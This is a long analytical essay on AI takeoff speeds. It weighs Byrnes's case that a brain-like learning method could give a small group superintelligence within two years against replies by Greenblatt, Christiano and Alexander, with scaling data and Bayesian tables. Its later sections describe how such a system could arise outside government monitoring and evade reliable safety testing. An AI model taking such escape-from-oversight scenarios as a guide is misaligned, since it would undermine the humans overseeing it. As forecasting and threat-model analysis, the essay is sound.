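Much of the confidence in smooth progress came from scaling laws for pretraining, so it matters whether reinforcement learning has anything similar. When OpenAI announced o1, it showed that the model's scores on competition mathematics rose steadily with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and with the compute used to answer.

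Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested this more thoroughly in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They found that the share of problems a model solves, *R*, follows an S-shaped curve as training compute *C* grows:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*M* / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the ceiling, *M* is the compute that brings the model halfway to the ceiling, and *B* controls how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 30%, its ceiling is 60% and *B* is 1, it scores 45% when compute equals *M*, 57% with ten times as much and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. The researchers fitted the curve to the early part of a very long training run and predicted the rest of it well.

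Reinforcement learning can therefore be predictable within a single recipe. But different recipes had different ceilings, and some that looked good early ended up worse than others. The formula also describes performance only on problems like those in training, and can't be used to predict which new abilities will follow. A developer who finds a recipe with a higher ceiling could exceed a forecast based on the old one.

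The steep slope since 2024 may also be partly temporary. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so it could be expanded many times over without adding much to the total. In the notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as for its pretraining, and that xAI used between 10% and 100% as much for Grok 4. Going from 10% to 100% multiplies reinforcement learning compute by ten but total training compute by only 1.8, which takes about five months at the usual growth rate. The next tenfold increase, with pretraining held constant, multiplies the total by 5.5 and takes more than a year. If gains depend on the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, progress from this source should slow once further expansion requires large increases in total compute.

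No such slowdown had appeared in the ECI by June 2026. Either the expansion still had room to continue, or better methods and AI assistance were compensating for its slowing. METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of a serious limit on algorithms, compute or data in the next twelve months, but its view of the possible limits changed several times during the investigation, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

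### Whether this was a new paradigm

On one view, the field has already been through a change of paradigm with little disruption. Developers switched from training models to imitate text to rewarding them for results, and the broadest available index jumped by less than a year's worth of progress. Much of this fits Christiano's expectations. The first reasoning models were only slightly better than the best existing ones, several companies had their own versions within months, and people used the early ones while they still had obvious weaknesses. The rate of progress also doubled, which doesn't contradict Christiano, since he expected it to speed up, but does count against anyone who thought the old trend would continue.

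On the other view, nothing fundamental changed, because every reasoning model starts as a pretrained language model. DeepSeek's model could learn from its rewards because pretraining had already given it a 15.6% success rate, whereas a network with random settings would have learned practically nothing. MuZero could learn without pretraining because even random play produces winners and losers. The change was also less abrupt than o1's release suggests, because OpenAI had been using reinforcement learning on language models since at least InstructGPT in 2022, with people's preferences as the reward.

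Researchers have tried to measure how much reinforcement learning adds to what a pretrained model can already do. Suppose a pretrained model solves a hard problem in 2% of its attempts. Its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 80%, users gain a great deal, but the model has only become more reliable at something it could already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that this was the usual pattern. The models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the pretrained models solved more when given enough attempts. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) then trained a small model for much longer and found that it could solve some tasks the pretrained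 version had failed on every attempt.

These experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, which have also had much more reinforcement learning. The results suggest that early reasoning models mostly used abilities they had gained in pretraining, and that models rely less on those abilities as reinforcement learning continues. If so, a field can move from one paradigm to the next gradually, with no single date on which to test whether progress stays smooth through the change.

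People who hold the first view can answer that the next method will probably start from pretrained models too. These models are already available, developers have spent billions on them, and a method that can use them will be useful sooner than one that can't. If so, the experience of 2024 is a good guide to what the change will look like, including the faster progress afterwards, though it is a much poorer guide to a method that isn't built around a text predictor.

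## The case that a different learning method would break the trend

Byrnes expects an abrupt change from language models to a method that doesn't centre on predicting text. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025 and added to since, he predicts that a small group will go from an AI few people take seriously to superintelligence in two years at most. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He guesses that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance instead think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

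His argument has five steps.

1. Language models will never reach superintelligence.
2. The human brain shows that a simpler and more efficient way of learning exists.
3. An AI that learned this way would need very little computing power.
4. Because it wouldn't imitate people, most of the work would come before it was useful for anything.
5. So very little work separates a system that seems irrelevant from superintelligence.

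### What language models might never do

Byrnes's example of general intelligence in 2025 was a system that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. People manage this without a more intelligent being assigning them tasks, but language models could do only parts of it. He thinks no further training or surrounding software will change that. He gives few reasons in public because, as he explains in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), if his ideas about what language models lack are right, publishing them could help someone build the missing part.

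Language models have improved a great deal since then, and in June 2026 Byrnes added a note regretting the word "plateau". He compared language models to chess programs, which beat their predecessors every couple of years but would never get past 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. He now claims that language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that are necessary for transforming the world. Early in 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he would probably have been surprised by how powerful they had become. He still thought they struggled more the further they got from anything people had already done or written about.

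Some results from 2026 count against this. Language models improved rapidly on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 and produced new mathematical results. Byrnes answers that mathematicians can follow the new proofs fairly quickly, using concepts they already have or can find in textbooks. The learner he has in mind would build whole bodies of new ideas, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go.

Byrnes admits that he finds it hard to use the supposed limit to predict what future language models won't do. That makes the first step hard to test, and it has become harder as he has narrowed the claim. But his argument doesn't need the full claim, because even if language models could reach superintelligence, but only slowly, a much more efficient method might get there first.

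### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes's main evidence that a better method exists is the cortex, the outer layer of the human brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning system that starts out random and consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. The instructions for the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, and they changed little between chimpanzees and humans. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex works. Dozens of theories contradict each other, and the simulations based on them do nothing useful.

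Byrnes also takes the brain as evidence that abilities could arrive together. He expects the work of adapting AI to each new job to disappear, whereas economists expect people to do it and many AI researchers expect AI systems to take it over. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot with a few hours of practice, and he thinks a single AI design could learn any job in the same way. If he is right, progress would no longer be smoothed by averaging over many separately learned skills, as it partly was in pretraining.

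Christiano's competition argument suggests that somebody would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that profitable technologies rarely have big breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize but might still have an elegant proof. These examples show that a simple idea can stay hidden for a long time. Wheels on suitcases didn't bring an enormous improvement as soon as someone thought of them, though, and the other examples don't show that a simple idea would.

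Ryan Greenblatt, whose estimates from AlphaGo Zero came up earlier, replied to Byrnes in the comments. He accepts that a powerful method may have a simple core but doubts that this makes it quick to develop. He says someone could explain the core of a modern language model in a 30-page guide, yet it took many years of research to develop. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

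Another commenter argued that evolution improves a design through small changes, most of which have to be useful on their own. The brain's way of learning should therefore consist of many innovations, perhaps twenty, that each helped when they appeared, and an AI with only some of them should already have some value. The commenter conceded that one innovation could still account for most of the value. A third participant pointed out that engineers who copy a finished machine don't have to repeat the steps by which it was developed. Someone who takes apart a modern steam engine and copies it piece by piece may not have a working engine until the last piece is in place.

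Byrnes agrees that incomplete versions will exist, but he expects them to do nothing that language models can't already do, so hardly anyone will be impressed until the method is nearly finished. The commenter objected that this is a reason to expect a lot of work before the first impressive system, but not a reason to expect little work after it. If there are twenty innovations to find, researchers might build an impressive system with eight and then spend years on the other twelve. Byrnes's argument requires the first impressive system to have nearly all of them, and the example of the cortex doesn't show that it would.

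### A data centre or a gaming computer

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics processor could run an AI as capable and as fast as a person, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take at most a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4, which was about 2 × 10^25 calculations. He expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips and to finish in a couple of weeks. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, training would take about 5 × 10^21 calculations, or one four-thousandth of GPT-4's total.

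Two weeks is about 1/500 of a 20-year human upbringing. Byrnes assumes that faster hardware, copies that gather experience in parallel and cutting out human inefficiencies would speed this up at least a hundredfold. His estimate rests mostly on his view of what the brain computes. He thinks this takes fewer calculations per second than one good graphics processor can do.

People who share his view often point out how little data humans need. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while companies train self-driving systems on billions of miles. But this comparison leaves out the roughly seventeen years the teenager has already spent learning how objects move and how other people behave. Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much such prior knowledge matters. When they disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't tell a ladder from a monster, the time people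 took to finish it rose from under two minutes to over twenty.

Byrnes doesn't dispute that teenagers have a head start when they learn to drive, but he says no existing general-purpose system could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also argues that a huge amount of visual data can't be what makes humans intelligent, because people who have been blind from birth are about as capable as anyone else.

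A method that learns from little data may still need a lot of computing power. Many of the known ways to learn more from each example, such as replaying old experience or planning with a model of the world, use more computation. People's quick learning is therefore weak evidence that such a method could run on a gaming computer. Estimates of how much computation the brain does are also very uncertain.

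Greenblatt argues that even if Byrnes's guess about the finished method is correct, early versions would be much less efficient, so the method would first become powerful on an enormous cluster of chips. He expects someone to use the method this way to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. Byrnes thinks researchers would make the method efficient first, since nobody would do a year-long training run if a few months of engineering could shorten it drastically.

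Which of them is right may depend on who has the method. A company with an idle data centre could use a thousand times more computing power than necessary and still benefit if it got the result a year before its rivals. A small group with ten chips would have to make the method efficient enough to run on them.

### Why the useful stage might be short

Byrnes thinks the imitation that made language models useful early also ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would learn from people without directly imitating them. If someone said something it didn't understand, it would notice its confusion and ask, whereas pretraining makes a language model more likely to repeat the words in a similar context. His example is that deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language created a new one together, which a language model trained on no grammatical text would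 never do.

A system that can't copy human understanding has to develop its own gradually, as AlphaZero did in chess. Byrnes argues that anything that could stop such a system from reaching superintelligence would also stop it from doing intellectual work that language models can't. Once it can do that work, more training and a little more research should take it well beyond people. He estimates that this research would take 0 to 30 person-years, so fifteen researchers could finish it within two years. He reads *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, as requiring millions of person-years for the same step.

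He estimates the elapsed time at zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would produce both the first system anyone found impressive and the first superintelligence, perhaps in the same week.

Greenblatt answers that chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the human range. He also calculates that an AlphaZero-like system would need 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from the level of a skilled person (about 2 standard deviations above the median) to strongly superhuman play (about 7.5). At the slower rate he expects for AI in general, the same improvement would take roughly 38,000 times as much.

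At the recent growth rate of 4.1 times a year, a 30-fold increase in compute takes a little over two years, a 300-fold increase takes four and a 38,000-fold increase takes more than seven. People would have those years with the intermediate systems only if the system was already using the largest available computers when it reached the skilled level. If it got there on ten chips, a company with 100,000 chips could give it 10,000 times as much compute straight away, and most of the improvement could happen at once. Byrnes's conclusion therefore depends more on the low compute requirement than on the comparison with AlphaZero.

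### Mixing the new method with language models

Greenblatt expects researchers to combine early versions of a new method with language models, or at least with a lot of imitation, because they would get useful results sooner. The new method would then join the existing trend and might make progress faster. Even if the brain learns little by imitation, he says, researchers could add far more imitation than any human gets and probably improve the system's performance.

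Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder understanding. He imagines a clever woman, Alice, with a brain implant that makes her say whatever she has heard other people say in similar situations. Predicting what her friend Bob would say would help her, but she can do that without saying it herself. He expects any system that depends on imitation to be no better than a language model. He also doubts that researchers could transplant parts of the brain's method into language models, because he thinks the cortex is the part that matters and AI researchers already know about most of the rest.

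Greenblatt replied that Alice's device isn't what he has in mind. Language models trained on large amounts of other people's code get better at many things besides repeating it. Researchers only have to find some way to use human data, even if the brain's own learning method doesn't use it.

Past experience mostly supports Greenblatt. The first AlphaGo began by imitating human experts, and reasoning models start from pretrained ones. Neither example involved a method as foreign to deep learning as the one Byrnes expects, but researchers wouldn't need to merge the two systems into one network. A language model could supply knowledge and write code while a weak new learner handled the parts of a job that require learning along the way. Companies would have good reason to pay for this combination well before the new learner was impressive by itself.

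Byrnes himself suggested an imperfect comparison in which language models correspond to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, under this comparison, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work. The new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast amounts of computing power. That would still be fast, but very different from a scenario in which a small group surprises an unprepared world.

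### What would set the pace

People who expect a gradual takeoff can argue that computers have advantages over brains, such as speed, size and the ability to make copies, and that developers will use these to make up for an unfinished method. The systems would then reach human level earlier and improve more slowly from there. Byrnes replies that this would still require a specific obstacle, one that lets the method do impressive work yet keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He says he can't think of one.

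Greenblatt suggests that the first systems to match top experts might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that researchers would take a while to close that gap. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining, a thousandfold improvement would take between six and seven years. At Ho's more recent guess of tenfold a year, it would take three years.

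Byrnes addresses those rates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He contrasts two views of how machine learning develops. In the first, researchers get close to the best possible efficiency soon after they start on a problem. In the second, they spend thousands of person-years finding and adding a long series of improvements that together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude. He holds the first view, and he thinks the history of language models is weak evidence for it, because Gundlach and colleagues could trace so little of the apparent progress to anything but the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. He also argues that a new method would improve faster than language models did, because it wouldn't depend on better training data and researchers could run inexpensive experiments quickly.

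Byrnes also expects that once people understand the broad outline of how the brain learns, they could look up the details in about 100,000 neuroscience papers whenever they got stuck. Greenblatt finds this possible but unlikely. By Byrnes's own account, neuroscientists can't agree on what the layers of the cortex do, so the papers would be useful only to someone who already knew which findings to trust.

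This argument doesn't require AI to improve itself. Byrnes uses a formula from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort people and machines put in divided by the difficulty of making progress. Many people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think the difficulty is high and rising, but that AI that does research will raise the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will drop when the method changes, so even a small and constant effort would be enough for a fast takeoff, and AI that could do research would only make it faster.

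Some people reply that language models will discover the new method themselves, which would make it part of the steady growth of automated research. Byrnes disagreed in 2025, comparing language models to search engines and programming tools. That comparison is much less convincing now, because METR thinks AI assistance probably accounts for much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But faster research wouldn't necessarily make the transition gradual, since it could compress 30 person-years of work into a few weeks.

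### Alexander's case for an unbroken trend

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. He was writing for people who think AGI must be far away if it needs a new paradigm.

He first estimates how long a new paradigm might take, using a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. Under this rule, something that has lasted *t* years has a *t* / (*t* + *x*) chance of lasting at least *x* more. The transformer is nine years old, so the next advance of that size has a 50% chance of arriving within nine years and a 25% chance of arriving within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the corresponding times are sixteen years and about five. Each estimate depends on a single past event, so it does little more than guard against overconfidence. Byrnes's own guess is 5 to 25 years.

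Alexander's second argument is that new paradigms have mattered because they let developers keep turning more computing power into better results after an old method stopped doing so. The leading companies won't risk switching while language models still improve with scale. If the improvement stops, they will spend a few months trying out the proposals they already have, and "scaling will continue from wherever it left off". The best forecast is therefore that the present trend will continue, even for someone who thinks language models will fail.

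Companies have usually switched methods before the old one failed. Hand-designed image recognition was still improving slowly when AlexNet overtook it. Google replaced its phrase-based translation system once the neural one was clearly better. Doubts about pretraining may have encouraged the move to reinforcement learning, but developers made it while pretraining still worked.

This supports the first half of Alexander's conclusion, because a company that switches as soon as the new method is slightly better will start close to the old trend, whether or not the old method can still improve. The second half, that progress would continue at the same rate, has less support, because progress became much faster when the method changed in Go, image recognition and language models.

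The existing supply of computing power also weakens his argument. Alexander notes that ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because developers had to scale up the transformer, and that a new method wouldn't face this delay because the data centres already exist. But progress stayed smooth partly because developers bought chips gradually. If a method much more efficient than language models goes straight from small experiments to a full-sized data centre, the results of its first big run will be far above the trend.

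A jump becomes more likely the longer companies put off trying alternatives. If they ignored other methods until language models failed, as Alexander assumes, those methods could improve on a small scale for years without anyone testing them on large computers. His forecast is more likely to be right if companies test promising methods early, as they have done before.

### Who is working on other methods

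A good deal of money has already gone into alternatives while language models are still improving. Researchers disagree about how much of the current approach to keep. Alexander reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning but won't be a language model, while the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects deep learning combined with something else. Byrnes thinks the decisive method most likely won't use deep networks at all.

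Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argued in April 2025 that AI systems should learn mostly from their own long-running experience instead of human data. Silver has since left DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, based on this idea. By 2025, one such system, DeepMind's Dreamer, had learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft without any human play to copy. Finding diamonds takes a long chain of steps, and Dreamer learned to do it by building a model of the game and practising inside it.

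LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion the following March. He wants systems that learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. Before he left, his colleagues at Meta trained a network called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. It could control robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded in 65 to 80% of attempts to pick up unfamiliar objects and place them elsewhere.

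Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that current models generalise dramatically worse than people do. His company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 but had not released a model by the end of that year, so outsiders couldn't judge its methods.

Other researchers are trying to build language models that keep learning after training, an ability usually called continual learning. In 2025 a group at MIT had a model write its own study notes about a new text and then train on them. Its score on questions about the text, answered without seeing it, rose from 33.5% to 47%. As the model trained on more texts, its scores on the earlier ones began to fall.

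None of these demonstrations comes close to replacing a language model at office work. This is consistent with both views, since Christiano expects a new method to start out weak and Byrnes expects it to seem irrelevant until shortly before the end. The investment is more useful for deciding between them. Byrnes thought a new paradigm would struggle to attract attention or earn much money until it could do things language models can't. But investors have put billions of dollars into alternatives without such results, as Christiano's argument would suggest, though they could be backing the wrong ones.

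### How little warning there would be

In the scenario Byrnes considers most likely, the decisive method would still be an obscure research topic two years before superintelligence. He compares it to probabilistic programming today, which has enthusiastic supporters, a few good benchmark results and some niche commercial uses. Probabilistic programming is a way of writing statistical models as computer programs. The new method might already have profitable uses in robotics, but it wouldn't be doing important intellectual work, and most people wouldn't regard it as a path to AGI.

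He doesn't expect its developers to sell it before it becomes superintelligent. They would need so few chips that they wouldn't need revenue to buy more, and their engineers would gain more by improving the system than by preparing a product. Some developers might also hold back because of worries about safety or the system's welfare. Therefore, Christiano's signs of a slow takeoff, such as world output doubling in four years, would not appear before the takeoff was over.

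Governments can keep track of huge data centres, but they could hardly monitor everyone who owns ten chips. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Testing would also be less reliable than for language models, because a system that keeps learning could fail a test one week and work out the answer the next. If one group were well ahead and kept its method secret, it could slow down to run safety tests, but Byrnes expects this to gain months at best.

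Byrnes also expects superintelligence to arrive in a world not wildly different from that of 2025. This looks less plausible now than when he wrote it, because language models are already speeding up AI research, and if they keep improving they could considerably change the economy and the politics of AI before a successor appears. People would then be more alert to new methods and have better tools for studying them. Byrnes doubts that this would make enough difference. He argues that even if mediocre general AI had been spreading around the world for five years, a far more capable system would still find opportunities and weaknesses that the mediocre systems had missed.

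People who knew what to look for might get some warning. By Byrnes's reasoning, a general-purpose system that learned to drive in 30 hours after exploring virtual worlds would be a very significant result, even if it had no commercial use. So would a group of systems that invented a grammatical language without having seen one. But outsiders would learn of such results only if the researchers published them, and Byrnes has urged AI researchers to keep their most important insights private so that dangerous AI arrives later.

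## How much the record since GPT-2 should change one's mind

Language models have improved steadily for seven years, but people who expect another kind of AI to take off suddenly often say this hardly affects their view. They may be right, depending on what their view and the opposing one led people to expect.

An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under the first, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong that support is. Suppose smooth progress had a 90% chance on one view and a 30% chance on another. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now think the first is three times as likely as the second. If smooth progress had a 90% chance on both views, they should still think the views equally likely, however long it continues.

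At least three hypotheses about large level jumps are in play:

- Frequent jumps: AI progress often jumps, whichever method developers use.
- Smooth within a method: progress is steady while developers scale up one way of learning, but may well jump when they switch to another.
- Smooth across methods: progress usually stays steady even when the method changes.

Byrnes's view is closest to smoothness within a method, and Christiano's to smoothness across methods.

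### An example with invented probabilities

The probabilities in this table are made up to show how the calculation works.

| Hypothesis | Chance that a year of pretraining brings no large jump | Chance that a change of method brings no large jump |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent jumps | 70% | 50% |
| Smooth within a method | 95% | 50% |
| Smooth across methods | 97% | 95% |

Suppose someone gives each hypothesis a one-third chance and then sees five years of pretraining without a large jump. The probability of five such years is 0.7^5, or 17%, if jumps are frequent, 77% if progress is smooth within a method, and 86% if it is smooth across methods. Dividing each figure by their sum gives the new probabilities. The same calculation can update them again after a change of method.

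| Hypothesis | At the start | After five smooth years | If a change of method then brings no jump | If it brings a jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent jumps | 33% | 9% | 7% | 16% |
| Smooth within a method | 33% | 43% | 30% | 75% |
| Smooth across methods | 33% | 48% | 63% | 8% |

The five smooth years nearly rule out the hypothesis that jumps are frequent, but they barely help distinguish between the other two, because smooth pretraining was very likely under both. With these numbers, a single smooth change of method distinguishes them as much as about 31 years of smooth pretraining would.

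The switch to reinforcement learning in 2024 is the obvious candidate for such a test, since it moved the broadest index by less than a year of progress. How strongly it counts as evidence depends on how likely a smooth switch was if progress is smooth only within a method. If the chance was 50%, the switch multiplies the odds that progress is smooth across methods by 1.9. But reasoning models start from pretrained ones, so someone who shares Byrnes's view could say that the method barely changed and that a smooth switch was 85% likely. The odds then rise by a factor of only 1.1. The right probability to use is the one that person would have given before the switch, which is hard to reconstruct now.

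### Many models, few paradigms

The dozens of models that appeared between GPT-2 and GPT-4.5 are separate data points about pretraining, but together they count as only one about how paradigms behave, because they had nearly everything in common. Their developers trained transformers to predict similar text on similar chips, and borrowed each other's improvements. If pretraining produces steady gains, all these models will show it, whether or not another paradigm would.

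The chance of a jump in the next paradigm depends heavily on how many independent cases the record contains. By Laplace's rule of thumb, if something has not happened in any of *n* independent cases, and nobody knew beforehand how common it was, the chance that it happens in the next case is 1/(*n* + 2). If 30 language models counted as 30 independent cases, the chance of a jump in the next paradigm would be about 3%. If they count as one case, it is 33%.

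The rule exaggerates the danger, because large jumps have historically been uncommon. Someone might start with a one in ten chance of a jump, held as firmly as if they had seen one jump in ten changes of method. One more smooth case would lower that to one in eleven, while thirty more would lower it to one in forty, so mistakenly counting models instead of paradigms still makes a big difference.

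Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* lists landmarks from neural networks in the 1950s and networks with several layers in 1967 to deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. Only two of them came after GPT-2: chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason in written steps in 2024. Both are ways of training or using a transformer language model. If the next change is as fundamental as the transformer itself, there is no comparable case in the years since GPT-2.

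Earlier changes of method in chess, Go, image recognition, translation and Atari games are weak evidence that progress stays smooth when methods change. The five cases are probably worth only two or three independent tests, because AlphaZero grew out of AlphaGo, EfficientZero grew out of MuZero, and all five new methods used deep networks. If all five were independent and each multiplied the odds of smoothness by 1.9, together they would multiply those odds by about 25. None of them involved a system that could do a wide range of work.

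### Combining the probabilities

The overall chance of a jump on the way to AGI depends on whether a new paradigm gets there first:

P(jump) = P(new paradigm) × P(jump | new paradigm) + P(no new paradigm) × P(jump | no new paradigm)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(jump | new paradigm) is the chance of a jump if a new paradigm leads to AGI.

Ryan Greenblatt estimated the first input in his 2025 comments on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*. Assuming AGI arrives before 2035, he gave language models about a 65% chance of essentially scaling up to it, or to the full automation of AI research, which leaves roughly 35% for something new. He counted reinforcement learning on top of a language model as part of the same paradigm. He said he hadn't thought the estimate through carefully, but that he could hardly imagine raising it above 90% or lowering it below 30%.

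The table shows the results across that range. It assumes a 2% chance of a jump without a new paradigm, also an invented figure. For the chance of a jump with a new paradigm, 10% and 25% are the middle and top of the rough range suggested by the history of technology, and 90% represents the view of someone who largely agrees with Byrnes.

| Chance of a new paradigm | 10% chance that it jumps | 25% chance | 90% chance |
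|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| 35% | 5% | 10% | 33% |
| 70% | 8% | 18% | 64% |

Two people who agree completely about language models can therefore reach very different estimates. If both use Greenblatt's 35%, one could put the overall chance at 5% and the other at 33%, depending only on how they expect a new paradigm to behave.

The smooth record since GPT-2 mainly lowers the chance of a jump without a new paradigm. Suppose someone cut that chance from 20% to 2% because of the record. If they also put the chance of a new paradigm at 35%, and the chance that it would bring a jump at 25%, their total chance of a jump would fall from 22% to 10%. That is a substantial change, but more evidence of this kind could not bring the total below about 9%, which is the chance that a new paradigm arrives and brings a jump.

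Steady progress can also make a new paradigm less likely to matter, since language models that keep improving have a better chance of reaching AGI first. This is probably the more important effect now that few people expect ordinary scaling to produce a huge jump. But drawing this conclusion requires evidence that language models are getting closer to doing everything AGI requires, and they can improve smoothly for years without reaching that point.

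Lindy's law, the rule of thumb Alexander used, gives another way to estimate the first input. It implies a 50% chance of another advance as large as the transformer by 2035, and a 36% chance of one as large as deep learning. Alexander expects advances to come faster than this because the number of AI researchers has grown quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them. These figures can't directly replace Greenblatt's 35%, because a new paradigm could arrive without being the first to reach AGI.

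The answer also depends on what counts as a jump. Greenblatt gave about a 10% chance that, before AI could fully automate AI research, a sudden advance in algorithms would deliver at least two years of AI progress at once. He equated two years of progress with perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for better algorithms. He gave about a 3% chance to a more extreme event, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He said he would probably go slightly higher if he gave more weight to the people who disagree with him.

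### Whether early revenue counts against a fast takeoff

Christiano argued in 2023 that the economic success of language models was already evidence for a slow takeoff. He wrote that both sides expected growth to become explosive eventually, so their disagreement was about how much AI would do before then. He expected general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI could double world output annually. Those who expected a fast takeoff thought the systems would earn less by that point, but nobody had specified how much less.

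He therefore spread the fast view's probability evenly across the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion a year. The bottom of the range represents ten people in a basement. He guessed that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023, which already used up two of the six factors of ten. A slow takeoff was certain to pass that level, while a fast one had only a two-thirds chance of doing so, which gives a ratio of 1.5 in favour of slow. The same reasoning gives these figures for someone who began with even odds:

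| Yearly AI revenue before takeoff | Share of the range used up | Ratio favouring a slow takeoff | Probability of a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1/3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 67% |
| $100 billion | 2/3 | 3 | 75% |
| $1 trillion | 5/6 | 6 | 86% |

Revenue has moved a long way up this table. At the growth rates Todd calculated for the leading AI companies, $1 billion in 2023 would have become about $15 billion by 2025, and another year at the pace of early 2026 would take it past $100 billion. Someone who had initially put the chance of a slow takeoff at 10% instead of 50% would be at only 25% by then.

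Christiano anticipated the complaint that no early observation could favour a fast takeoff under this scheme. He compared the situation to two people disagreeing about when the world will end. One is certain it will end on a particular date, while the other thinks it could end at any moment before then. Each day that passes fairly makes the second person's view less likely. Another participant pointed out that the same evidence also favours people who think AGI is impossible, since they didn't expect it to have arrived either.

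Byrnes rejected the calculation. He didn't think language models were on the path to AGI, so his belief in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much money they would make. He would forecast their revenue by looking at what they could do and how large the markets were. He objected that Christiano had no right to invent a forecast for him and then mark him down when it failed.

Christiano replied that the comparison fails once someone makes a claim about takeoff. If software that isn't AGI transforms the world first, takeoff has been slow, whatever happens when AGI arrives. Anyone who expects a fast takeoff must therefore expect earlier software to have a limited effect, unless they think AGI is so close that there is no time for a larger one. He allowed that someone could be sure the limit lay between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case no evidence would count until revenue got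 that high. But he asked what principle would make $1 trillion possible and $10 trillion impossible.

Byrnes suggested that language models might end up mattering about as much as the internet or the printing press and then stop improving. He also thought $1 billion was too low a threshold to be informative, because hardly anyone could have expected AI to stay below it. The translation industry alone was supposedly worth $60 billion a year, and tourists had been using bad automatic translation since the 1990s. In his view, Christiano was claiming credit for an obvious prediction when the controversial one, that such systems would eventually earn over $100 trillion, remained untested.

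Christiano didn't think it had been obvious beforehand that a system trained to imitate text could handle customer support or write useful code. He considered such progress nearly certain if large deep-learning systems were going to transform the world, and at most 25% likely otherwise, which is a likelihood ratio of at least four. His probability that scaling up deep learning would soon transform the world had risen from 25% to 50%. (A ratio of exactly four would have raised it to 57%.) Byrnes agreed that anyone who hadn't expected language models to become so capable, including himself, had to change their mind somewhat, but he didn't think the revenue figure added anything.

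A commenter defending Yudkowsky said a ratio of four was too small to make much visible difference to someone who started out confident. Christiano answered that evidence about messy questions rarely comes in larger amounts. Going from 99.9% confidence to 50% takes about ten doublings of the odds, so a person who ignores a couple of doublings every few years will never notice that they are wrong.

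Christiano has the stronger argument about whether the evidence is relevant at all. A fast takeoff, as usually defined, happens before weaker AI has visibly transformed the world, so anyone forecasting one needs a view about how far language models will go. But Byrnes is right that their revenue is little evidence of how the brain learns or how quickly someone could build a system that learned the same way. In terms of the formula, rising revenue lowers the chance that a new paradigm reaches AGI first, but barely changes the chance of a jump if one does.

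Yudkowsky's position is more open to challenge from this record than Byrnes's, because he did expect AI to have little effect on the economy before AGI. In another of the 2021 conversations, he explained that companies would be content to build industries that were mostly human with one AI component. When Richard Ngo asked whether GPT-3 counted against him, Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the similar views of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, because Amodei had made something like a prediction in advance. Yudkowsky could not recall making any notable predictions of his own about which abilities would come before AGI, and said he mostly couldn't derive such predictions from his picture of the future.

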